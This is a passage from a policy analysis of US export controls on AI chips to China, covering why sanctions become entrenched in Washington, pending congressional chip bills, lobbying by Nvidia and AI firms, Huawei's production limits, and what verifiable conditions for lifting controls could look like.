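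Chinese officials may conclude that relief simply depends on who Trump listens to. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions within the administration. She thought China now had to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. If Beijing sees it that way, courting Trump and waiting out his rivals will look more useful than changing its own policies.

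It is harder to say whether the November rule broke a promise. China had kept its mineral controls suspended, so from its perspective, the United States had imposed a new restriction on a government that was complying. But the United States had also kept the affiliates rule suspended, and its published account of the Busan deal contained no promise to stop adding chip controls. The two governments had described the deal separately instead of signing a joint text. Similarly, in 1991 Baker and the Chinese foreign ministry gave different versions of China's missile pledge. One sentence stating whether the truce covered new chip controls would have made clear whether the American rule was a breach.

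I put most weight on what both governments did after the rule appeared. China extended the gallium suspension despite a measure it called coercion, and the truce survived, so a small, reversible bargain held under strain for at least a few weeks.

The two sets of restrictions also differ in what happens if nobody acts. China's suspended mineral controls come back on 10 January unless its commerce ministry extends the pause. The American chip controls have no expiry date and stay in force until someone in Washington is willing to take responsibility for easing them.

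## Why are controls hard to remove in Washington?

Officials take the blame if they ease a control and something goes wrong, and they often cannot ease one alone. Both problems tend to get worse as a control ages. Researchers call this entrenchment, meaning that a restriction becomes hard to remove whatever the target does. Entrenchment matters to Beijing because it makes a concession less likely to bring relief.

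### How long do sanctions last?

Many sanctions end quickly, but a few last for generations. Felbermayr and colleagues report that, in the Global Sanctions Data Base, 5.4 percent of sanctions imposed in the 1950s were still in force in 2023. The share is smaller for each of the next three decades.

Among sanctions that have ended, those imposed in the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, those from the 1960s lasted 9 years, and those from the 2010s lasted 2.7 years. Sanctions may be getting shorter, but these averages exaggerate the trend because they leave out sanctions still in force. Suppose governments impose ten sanctions in 2015, of which five will last two years and five will last thirty. In 2023, the average for the sanctions that have ended will be two years, although the average for all ten is 16.

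Governments are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, and Felbermayr and colleagues suggest one reason is that senders keep the sanctions that cost them least for longest. They also cite Caetano and colleagues, who estimated separately what makes targets comply and what makes senders give up. Targets were less likely to comply with trade sanctions than with financial ones, and senders were more likely to abandon trade sanctions. A chip control restricts trade, so both results make it somewhat more likely that the United States will abandon the control than that China will comply with it.

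In data from Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam's *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (2004), changes of leader were strongly related to the end of sanctions in non-democracies but unrelated to it in democracies. This fit their theory that leaders keep or drop a sanction according to the interests of the people who keep them in office. A new dictator may depend on a different clique from the last one, whereas a new president answers to much the same voters and interest groups.

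The later study by Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest did link new leaders to senders giving in, and it probably deserves more weight because it used more cases. The chip controls fit the older finding fairly well so far. Trump dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and eased the review policy for some chips, but kept the licence requirement.

### Who has the power to lift a control?

BIS can change a chip threshold about as easily as it can set one. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau from the usual requirement to take public comments before changing a rule, and shields most of the bureau's decisions from court review. So a president who wants to ease a control needs the cooperation of only a few appointees.

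Removing a company from the Entity List is harder than adding one. The committee that runs the list has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. When four departments vote, three can put a company on the list, and afterwards any one of the four can keep it there. If each department has an 80 percent chance of supporting a removal, and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is only about 41 percent (0.8⁴). A department that loses can take the dispute to more senior officials and eventually to the president, so a determined president can still get a company off the list.

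A restriction that Congress has written into law is much harder to remove, because Congress has to pass another law to lift it. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) gives a precedent from the period of the missile talks with China. Congress worried that satellite exports were passing technology to Beijing, so in the defence bill for 1999 it classed commercial satellites as weapons and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress did not give presidents back the power to reverse this until January 2013, and it kept the ban on exports to China.

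The embargo on Cuba became harder to lift once a law set the terms for lifting it. President Kennedy imposed the full embargo in 1962, and until the 1990s a president could have lifted most of it without Congress. In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small planes flown by an exile group from Florida. Within weeks Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which wrote the embargo into law. The president may suspend it only once Cuba has a transition government that has freed all political prisoners, legalised political activity, dissolved the state security department and promised elections within 18 months. That government may not include Fidel or Raúl Castro.

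These conditions are clear, and an inspector could check most of them. But they required Cuba's leaders to give up power, so they gave those leaders no reason to make smaller changes. President Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and loosened the rules on travel and trade, but he had no authority to end the embargo.

The Jackson–Vanik amendment set a condition that its target could meet and eventually did. Congress passed it as part of the Trade Act of 1974, mainly to make the Soviet Union let Jews emigrate. It denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration, although the president could waive it a year at a time. Russia opened its borders after the Soviet collapse, and in 1994 President Clinton certified that it fully complied.

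Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until December 2012, 18 years later. In the meantime, members used it for other purposes, including as leverage in a dispute over Russian limits on American chicken. They repealed it after Russia joined the World Trade Organization, when keeping it would have denied American exporters the benefits of Russian membership. The same law imposed new sanctions on Russian officials over human rights.

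Russia had normal tariffs throughout those 18 years because presidents kept suspending the restriction, so the delay did limited economic harm. Still, meeting the published condition did not remove the law, because the amendment let a president certify compliance but only Congress could take the country off the list permanently.

### Where the chip bills stand

Congress is close to writing chip controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one the measures needed before joining the defence package, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip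 Sales to China* (2026). Congress has yet to vote on the package.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

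| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 | Nearest thing to an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones | Passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill | Sales can proceed once American demand is met |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China, and let Congress review sales of others | In the defence package | The ban ends after 18 months unless extended |
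| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | In the defence package | None, since it governs tracking and not sales |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chip-making tools, including Dutch and Japanese ones | In the defence package | None for China, though allies get 150 days to adopt matching controls |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over chips that foreigners use through a network | Passed the House by 369 to 22 in January 2026 and went to a Senate committee | BIS could ease any rule it wrote under the act |

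None of the five would end a restriction in response to a change in the Chinese government's conduct. The Remote Access Security Act would do little to entrench the controls, because it authorises BIS to regulate (PolicySoup's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*), and an agency that may write a rule can usually withdraw it. Senator Dave McCormick supports separate language against remote access in the defence package.

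The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), introduced in the House by Representative Brian Mast, comes closest to setting conditions for lifting controls. As introduced, it would cancel existing licences for sales to China and freeze new ones. The freeze would end 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy on chip exports, so ending it would depend on action by the U.S. government.

After that, before approving a licence, officials would have to certify that the sale would not reduce the American advantage in total computing power. Almost no sale could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because every chip that goes to China narrows the gap. Officials would also have to explain how the licence dealt with military-civil fusion, if the buyer's country had such a policy. If Beijing abandoned the policy, officials would no longer have to give that explanation, but China would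 still be named as a "country of concern".

Mast's text treated Venezuela differently, listing it only "under the regime of" Nicolás Maduro. A change of government would therefore have taken it off the list. Congress can evidently write an exit condition in a few words when it wants to, although this one, like the Cuban terms, required a leader to lose power.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It would require officials to refuse every licence for the most advanced chips and to give Congress 30 days to block sales of less advanced ones like the H200. The Senate's version, which Senator Jim Banks described in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), limits the outright ban to 18 months.

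Notice to Congress is a weaker barrier than it sounds. It is modelled on the arms sales law, which lets Congress block a sale by resolution but normally requires two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. Khawam counts about 300 attempts since the 1970s, none of which blocked a sale. The informal practice around that law matters more, because the State Department generally won't proceed with a sale while the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee objects. If the same practice developed for chips, any of four legislators could hold up a licence that both presidents had agreed on.

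The *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, a draft from the Democratic side of the House China committee, would have made controls much harder to remove by requiring Congress to approve each export. The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, lets a licence for an H200 go ahead if Congress does nothing.

### Who gains from a control, and who pays?

Sanctions usually hurt the sender's economy very little, which makes them easy to keep. Chip controls are unusual because one very rich company, Nvidia, bears much of the cost. Nvidia can afford lobbyists and the president listens to its chief executive, so the controls ought to be easier to remove than most, and at times they have been. Khawam attributes the failure of the GAIN AI Act in 2025 to lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, and Banks says that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it.

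The lobbying against the AI OVERWATCH Act was cruder. Shortly before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it in similar words within two days. Two of them made the same typing error, writing "Al" with a lowercase L instead of "AI". Nobody has shown who organised the campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it, though Jensen Huang openly opposed the bill.

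AI developers have different interests from chipmakers. They compete with Chinese firms that would benefit from better hardware, and they buy the chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to China. Anthropic backs several of the bills, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In September 2026 the company left a large technology trade group that was trying to soften the bills. It says it supports the controls for national security reasons, but the controls also suit its business.

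OpenAI called for strict chip controls in March 2025 but has since gone quiet, according to congressional aides and lobbyists cited in Stan's *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and later agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease. Those deals would explain the silence, but so would one lobbyist's account that OpenAI did not want to challenge the president.

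Companies may also say different things in public and in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia staff told him they could meet the requirements, as Newsroom America reported in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

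A new law can create its own supporters. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would exempt approved American cloud companies from some licensing when they install chips in countries outside the restricted list. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle could all qualify. Once they had built data centres abroad under that exemption, they would have a reason to defend the act, even if they had been indifferent to restricting China. Similarly, the GAIN AI Act would give American chip buyers priority, which they would lose if Congress passed the act and later repealed it.

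Lifting a control is riskier for politicians than keeping it. If BIS keeps a useless control, Nvidia loses sales that few voters will hear about. If BIS lifts one and the chips turn up in a Chinese weapons laboratory, the official who signed the rule may have to explain it at a televised committee hearing. Having followed published conditions gives that official little protection if the public regards China as an enemy, the word John Moolenaar used when he welcomed the November rule.

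A scandal can then make a difficult vote easy. Scott announced his support shortly before opening a hearing on Nvidia's compliance with export controls. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, and Banks accused him of now supporting the kind of bill Nvidia had fought. By then Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less to lose from a ban than a year earlier. The companies with the most reason to seek relief from controls may stop asking once they have planned their business without it.

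### Each closed gap adds a rule

Controls also become harder to remove as they accumulate. Each time officials close a gap, they add another rule, often with its own legal basis and its own supporters.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but its Californian subsidiary, Aivres, was not listed. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. These computers served customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) attributes these findings to The New York Times.

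The United States has at least four ways to close such a gap. BIS can list the subsidiary, revive the suspended affiliates rule or restrict the rental of the computers, as it did in November. Congress can require the chips to report their location. Each method catches cases the others miss, so officials have a reason to use several.

If Beijing met some condition and the United States wanted to let ByteDance use those computers again, easing the licence policy for Blackwell chips would not be enough. The supplier would also need permission to serve a Chinese customer from a data centre abroad, and if the affiliates rule had come back, Inspur's subsidiary would need its own licence. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, the chips might be prohibited whatever BIS decided. If there were five such obstacles, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being cleared in time, the chance of clearing all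 five would be about 59 percent.

Officials can neutralise several rules without repealing any of them by issuing a single order to approve a class of licences, much as presidents used waivers to get round the Jackson–Vanik amendment. But the rules remain in place and can be applied again, and anyone who proposes repealing one has to argue for reopening what Congress and BIS have both called a loophole.

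Removing controls can also require action by allied governments. If the MATCH Act leads the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own laws on chip-making tools, a later American president will not be able to repeal them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that partners already struggle to plan, because the president has relaxed the controls while Congress has tried to tighten them. A partner that tightened its law to satisfy Washington may hesitate to reverse it when only one administration has asked.

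### Does the easing of 2025 show the opposite?

The most obvious objection is that controls hardly seem entrenched if one person can loosen them quickly. Trump went from restricting the H20 to approving the H200 in eight months. No committee stopped him, and China met no condition.

The objection is right about the review policy, which was always the easiest part to change. The licence requirement, the Entity List and the controls on chip-making tools stayed in place. The easing also provoked much of the present effort to limit the president's power to loosen controls. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 decision. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes the bill as a response to the administration's plans. Congress took over satellite controls in the law of 1999 for a similar reason,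 because it thought a president had been too generous.

Easy reversal makes it more believable that a president can deliver relief, but less believable that the relief will last. It also gives the target hope of getting relief without complying. The table uses the earlier model to combine these effects. In it, p is the chance that the president can deliver relief multiplied by the chance that the relief lasts, and q is again the chance of lasting relief without compliance. The numbers are invented, with relief still worth 100 to Beijing and compliance reducing its payoff by 20.

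| Kind of control | Relief arrives after compliance | Relief then lasts | p | q | Expected gain from complying | Beijing's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule the president can change | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 15 | Resists |
| Law with a condition China can meet | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 30 | Complies |
| Law with no such condition | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 2 | Resists |

In this example, the president's promise is the most likely to bring lasting relief, but Beijing still resists because it has a fair chance of getting the same relief by waiting or by courting the president. A law with an achievable condition works better, even though Congress may delay relief, as it did with Russia. The least effective option is a law without an achievable condition, like the bills now in the defence package.

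The law's advantage depends on relief lasting longer once Congress has agreed to it, which is plausible but far from certain. Congress took back the normal tariff treatment it had granted Russia in April 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. If Congress repealed a chip ban, BIS could immediately impose a new one under its general powers, so lasting relief would also require some limit on BIS.

A promise that one person can reverse may be enough when the target can also reverse its concession, as with rare earths, but it is poorly suited to a concession that is hard to undo, such as opening a weapons laboratory.

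Beijing seems to have changed its approach in response to the reversals. It lobbied hard for better chips under Biden but has held back from buying them under Trump. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called Beijing's refusal of the H200 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", though protecting Chinese chipmakers is another likely motive.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would leave China with less to gain by waiting for Blackwell chips. If it became law in December 2026, its 18-month ban would run until June 2028, about seven months before Trump is due to leave office. Until then, he could not offer Beijing the best American chips in return for anything, even a commitment on military AI that inspectors had verified.

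## Does relief lose its value as China builds its own chips?

By June 2028 Beijing may also have less use for American chips. Restrictions become entrenched in the target country too, as companies and ministries invest in substitutes, get used to having no foreign rivals, and may end up preferring that the restriction stay. This lowers V, the value to China of lasting relief, while entrenchment in Washington lowers p, the chance that compliance brings that relief.

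### Who in China gains from the controls?

Huawei has the most to lose if Nvidia returns. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of China's AI computing market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so many of Huawei's customers would once have bought from Nvidia.

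Other firms and officials have similar interests. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, grew from almost nothing to 5 percent of the world memory market in five years, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. An investment company owned by the Shanghai government backs Biren, which designs processors to replace Nvidia's. The Cipher Brief reports that an American industry association puts Chinese state support for semiconductors between 2014 and 2030 at well over $150 billion.

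Relief is worth less to China once it has spent the money to build its own chip factories. Suppose a factory costs 50 to build, and using its chips then costs 5 a year more than using imported ones. If the United States offers imports before construction starts, China saves the 50 as well as the 5 a year. Once the factory is running, the same offer saves only the 5 a year, and the factory may lose customers it needs.

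Software has a similar effect. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which Huawei can then fix for later developers. Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's, so Huawei has a reason to want Nvidia kept out for longer.

Unlike Chinese chipmakers, China's internet companies would mostly benefit from relief, because they need computing power now. Alibaba has both interests, since it wants Nvidia's chips and also designs its own. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight Beijing gives to each group. Beijing could protect Chinese chipmakers without the American controls by keeping Nvidia out itself, but it would then have to refuse its own internet companies.

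### When would an offer stop being worth taking?

Suppose relief is worth 100 to Beijing today and its value halves every three years. After t years it is worth 100 × 2^(−t/3). Complying costs 20 and raises the chance of lasting relief by 0.3, so by the earlier inequality Beijing should accept as long as

0.3 × 100 × 2^(−t/3) > 20

This holds until t = 3 × log₂(1.5), or about 1.75 years.

| Years from now | Value of relief | Expected gain from complying | Cost of complying | Beijing's choice |
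|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Complies |
| 1 | 79 | 24 | 20 | Complies |
| 1.75 | 67 | 20 | 20 | Is indifferent |
| 3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | Resists |

Any delay between accepting the offer and receiving the chips uses up some of this time. Rule B, the invented control described at the start, required twelve months of clean inspections. If the chips' value on arrival is what matters, the target would have to accept such an offer within about nine months. A more believable promise would allow more time. Raising the gap in probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6 keeps the offer attractive for another three years, because doubling the gap offsets one halving of the relief's value.

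The value of relief could also rise. Suppose it is worth only 50 today. Beijing refuses because its expected gain is 15 and it would lose 20 by complying. If better foreign chips and growing demand for computing raise the value of relief by 20 percent a year, and the loss from complying stays at 20, the offer becomes worth taking after about 19 months. If AI's growing importance also raised the loss from giving up its military uses by 20 percent a year, Beijing would keep refusing.

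### How much can Huawei make?

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, and they are much faster. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

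Huawei could not make even this many chips from Chinese parts alone. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips | Can the supply continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Yes, but it suits fewer tasks |
| High-bandwidth memory from a foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | The stockpile should run out in 2026 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | Yes, and it is growing |
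| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Uncertain |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates speculative, but the effect of losing the stockpile is clearer. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, in 2028 it would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year and hardly more than Huawei's own output in 2026.

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes have varied widely. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies (single pieces of silicon) in 2026. Huawei's recent AI chips use two dies each, so this meant up to about 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's later estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time.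 Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000 that year.

Analysts have tended to underestimate how many chips Huawei would make. Their estimates of its share of computing power have been more accurate, because Nvidia's output also grew quickly. Even with its high assumptions, the Council estimated Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

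Analysts also differ on how much China's factories hold Huawei back. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process about 60,000 silicon wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. If SMIC used that capacity only for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. The Council stresses that export controls on chip-making tools have left SMIC with an older process. These views are compatible because SMIC may be able to make many fairly weak dies. Its best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for comparable processes, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12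 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Huawei is moving quickly despite these limits. In September 2026 it said it would launch its next chip for training AI models in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

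Chinese companies have more computing power than Huawei's output alone provides, because they also own older Nvidia chips, smuggle newer ones and rent others abroad. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. That is close to Rhodium Group's estimates and much smaller than the 25-fold difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026. The gap is wider at some of the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

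### Is access losing or gaining value?

Access seems to have become more valuable to Chinese companies in 2026. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. A worldwide memory shortage probably explains part of the rise, and the prices came from one unnamed person. But if Chinese chips had become good substitutes, buyers would have had little reason to pay three times as much for an older Nvidia chip.

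Demand is also growing at least as fast as Chinese supply. Capital spending by China's large technology companies should rise from $57 billion in 2025 to $118 billion in 2026, according to a forecast in The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That is a 107 percent increase, compared with the 60 percent growth Huawei expected in its AI chip revenue. The comparison is rough because capital spending also covers buildings and electrical equipment.

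ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that meets the export rules. At list price the cards would cost more than $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026.

Whether this continues depends on what the United States offers. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. If it succeeds, its 2027 chip will do as much arithmetic as the H200, and its late-2028 chip will do twice as much. An offer limited to the H200 would then lose value quickly, perhaps faster than in the worked example, although Huawei's limited output would still leave the H200 some value. An offer of Nvidia's newest chips would hold its value much better. Those chips are rated to do about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's best chip today, and Epoch AI expects that ratio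 to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

High-bandwidth memory is worth a great deal to Huawei now, because its supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and importing it would help China's own industry. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, and only 11 times as much in 2028. An offer to relax the memory controls would therefore lose value sooner than an offer of the newest chips.

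The value of foreign chips to China could fall suddenly after 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That is more than ten times Epoch's estimate of what Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2028. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86 percent of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track. But a high market share is weak evidence that the shortage will be over, because Chinese firms would also dominate the market if Beijing closed it to Nvidia.

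Better algorithms could reduce the value of chips too. Chatham House argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because companies such as DeepSeek have learned to build competitive models with less computing power. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that reaching any given level of ability takes less computing power each year, while building the best models takes more. Foreign chips would therefore lose value for China if it were content to stay a few months behind, but gain value if it wanted to lead.

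The figures support a stable or rising value for relief on the newest chips until about 2028. For relief on the H200 and memory, they support the declining value used in the worked example.

### Does Beijing want the chips at all?

The prices show how much companies value access, but the Chinese government would decide whether to make a concession for it. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that the government does not want American chips in China's AI systems, because the United States could exploit the dependence "anytime it wants". He writes that officials know Huawei's chips will be worse for training for some time, but prefer this to permanent dependence. In his view, the controls only help the government's push for self-sufficiency.

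If MacCarthy is right, V is low for the government however much Alibaba would pay. The high prices would then show how much hardship Beijing will tolerate, and a longer shortage would not make it more willing to bargain.

Supporters of the controls answer that the shortage still holds China back. Sanders expects China to build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually, and says the question is whether the United States should equip China to compete in the meantime. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who also spoke to The Cipher Brief, says a self-sufficient China would pose a greater risk of surprise. But he thinks the United States could never have kept China dependent, and he values the controls because they give the United States more time.

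This is an argument for denial, so it can be correct even if MacCarthy is right about what Beijing wants. But MacCarthy goes too far in claiming that the controls only help China become self-sufficient. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but the controls on memory and chip-making tools limit what Huawei can sell them.

The two camps also agree that chips should stay out of talks on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject trading better chips for Chinese limits on open-source models. They would rather the two governments share safety methods that each has its own reasons to adopt. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, also wants them left out of the safety talks. If China will adopt a safety measure in its own interest, the United States need not offer chips in return. But this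 approach is unlikely to produce a concession that Beijing would be reluctant to make, such as inspections of its weapons laboratories.

### What do China's import limits show?

Beijing's response to US licensing of the H200 gives some indication of how much it wants American chips. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the nearly 880,000 H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running trained models.

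This division matches the strengths of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but went back to Nvidia because even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it computes, and a version of the Ascend 950 may offer about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's much faster B300.

So Beijing admits some American chips for work that Chinese chips do badly. But if relieving the shortage were its main concern, it would not have left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Fear of being cut off can't fully explain this either, because chips that China has already received keep working, unless Beijing really believes they contain a remote switch. Protecting Huawei's sales better explains why Beijing reserves inference, the work Huawei's chips do best, for domestic chips.

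If Beijing was also holding out for a better offer, as McGuire suggested, it had not received one by early December.

Policy, not demand, now largely determines Nvidia's sales in China. Jensen Huang had told investors that the company's market share there had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia's licensed sales in China ran at a rate of $9.6 billion a year, four-fifths of what Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026. That quarter's sales were only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, so the company could manage without them when the shipments stopped.

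### Could published conditions have slowed the drive for self-reliance?

China's drive for self-reliance began well before October 2022. Large state support dates from 2014, and Huawei started replacing American technology after the first Trump administration cut off its access in 2019. By 2024 Huawei was selling a phone with 33 Chinese components and five foreign ones. Conditions published in 2022 would have come too late to prevent any of this.

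The controls may have changed both the size and the direction of China's chip programme. According to CSIS, China responded to them by redoubling its existing efforts. Its government had put most of its money into manufacturing, assuming that it would keep its access to Western technology, but it then began spending heavily on research as well.

An invented example gives a rough limit on how much conditions could have reduced China's spending. Suppose China would have spent 100 on chips without the controls and spends 150 with them. Conditions could affect only the extra 50. If Beijing thought they gave it a 30 percent chance of lasting relief and cut the extra spending in proportion, it would spend 15 less, a tenth of the total. It would probably cut less than that, because a domestic chip industry is also insurance against the 70 percent chance that the controls remain.

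The easing of export controls in 2025 and 2026 is a partial test of whether relief can slow China's drive to build its own chips. Beijing limited imports of the better chips on offer, and Huawei brought its next training chip forward. If actual chips did not slow the drive, a promise of chips would be unlikely to. But the offer carried no assurance that it would last, and it came after China had spent heavily on replacements. It is therefore better evidence about what conditions for lifting controls could achieve now than about what they could have achieved in 2022.

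Published conditions would be most likely to influence China's purchases of training chips, where Beijing already allows some imports and Huawei is furthest behind.

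## What could the conditions ask for, and how could compliance be checked?

Training chips give the United States something to offer, but it would also have to decide what to ask for. American complaints since 2022 range from nuclear weapons design to the fear that AI systems will soon build their own successors, so the possible demands differ enormously in size. A demand can serve as a condition for lifting controls if it passes four tests:

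- The Chinese government is able to meet it.
- Outsiders can observe whether China has met it.
- Meeting it costs China less than the relief is worth.
- Meeting it removes a reason for the control.

The last test is easy to overlook because it concerns the sender's interests. The 15 percent charge on H20 sales passed the other three. Nvidia could afford it, the Treasury could count the money, and the sales were worth more than the charge. But the charge would do nothing for Washington's security concerns, as Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objected. An H20 in a Chinese supercomputer does the same work whether or not Nvidia has paid, so officials who wanted to restrict the chip before the payment had the same reasons to restrict it afterwards.

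The tests conflict. China could meet a small demand easily while giving up little, but most of the reasons for the controls would remain. A demand large enough to remove those reasons may require China to give up more than any chips are worth. The sender can reduce this conflict by offering relief in proportion to the concession, so that a small concession earns some licences rather than an end to the licence requirement.

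### Conditions on a buyer and conditions on a state

The charge on H20 sales also applied to a company. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) treats such deals as a replacement for technology policy. The deals required nothing of the Chinese government. Conditions on Chinese buyers are more useful. For example, Alibaba could keep a record of everyone who uses its chips remotely and let auditors read it. If Alibaba broke the terms, BIS could cancel its licence without punishing Tencent.

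But Alibaba can't promise what its government will do. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence services, so officials could overrule a buyer that wanted to keep the army off its servers. A willing buyer can also fail a check because the commerce ministry won't arrange the visit. Only the government can promise to admit inspectors or restrain its armed forces.

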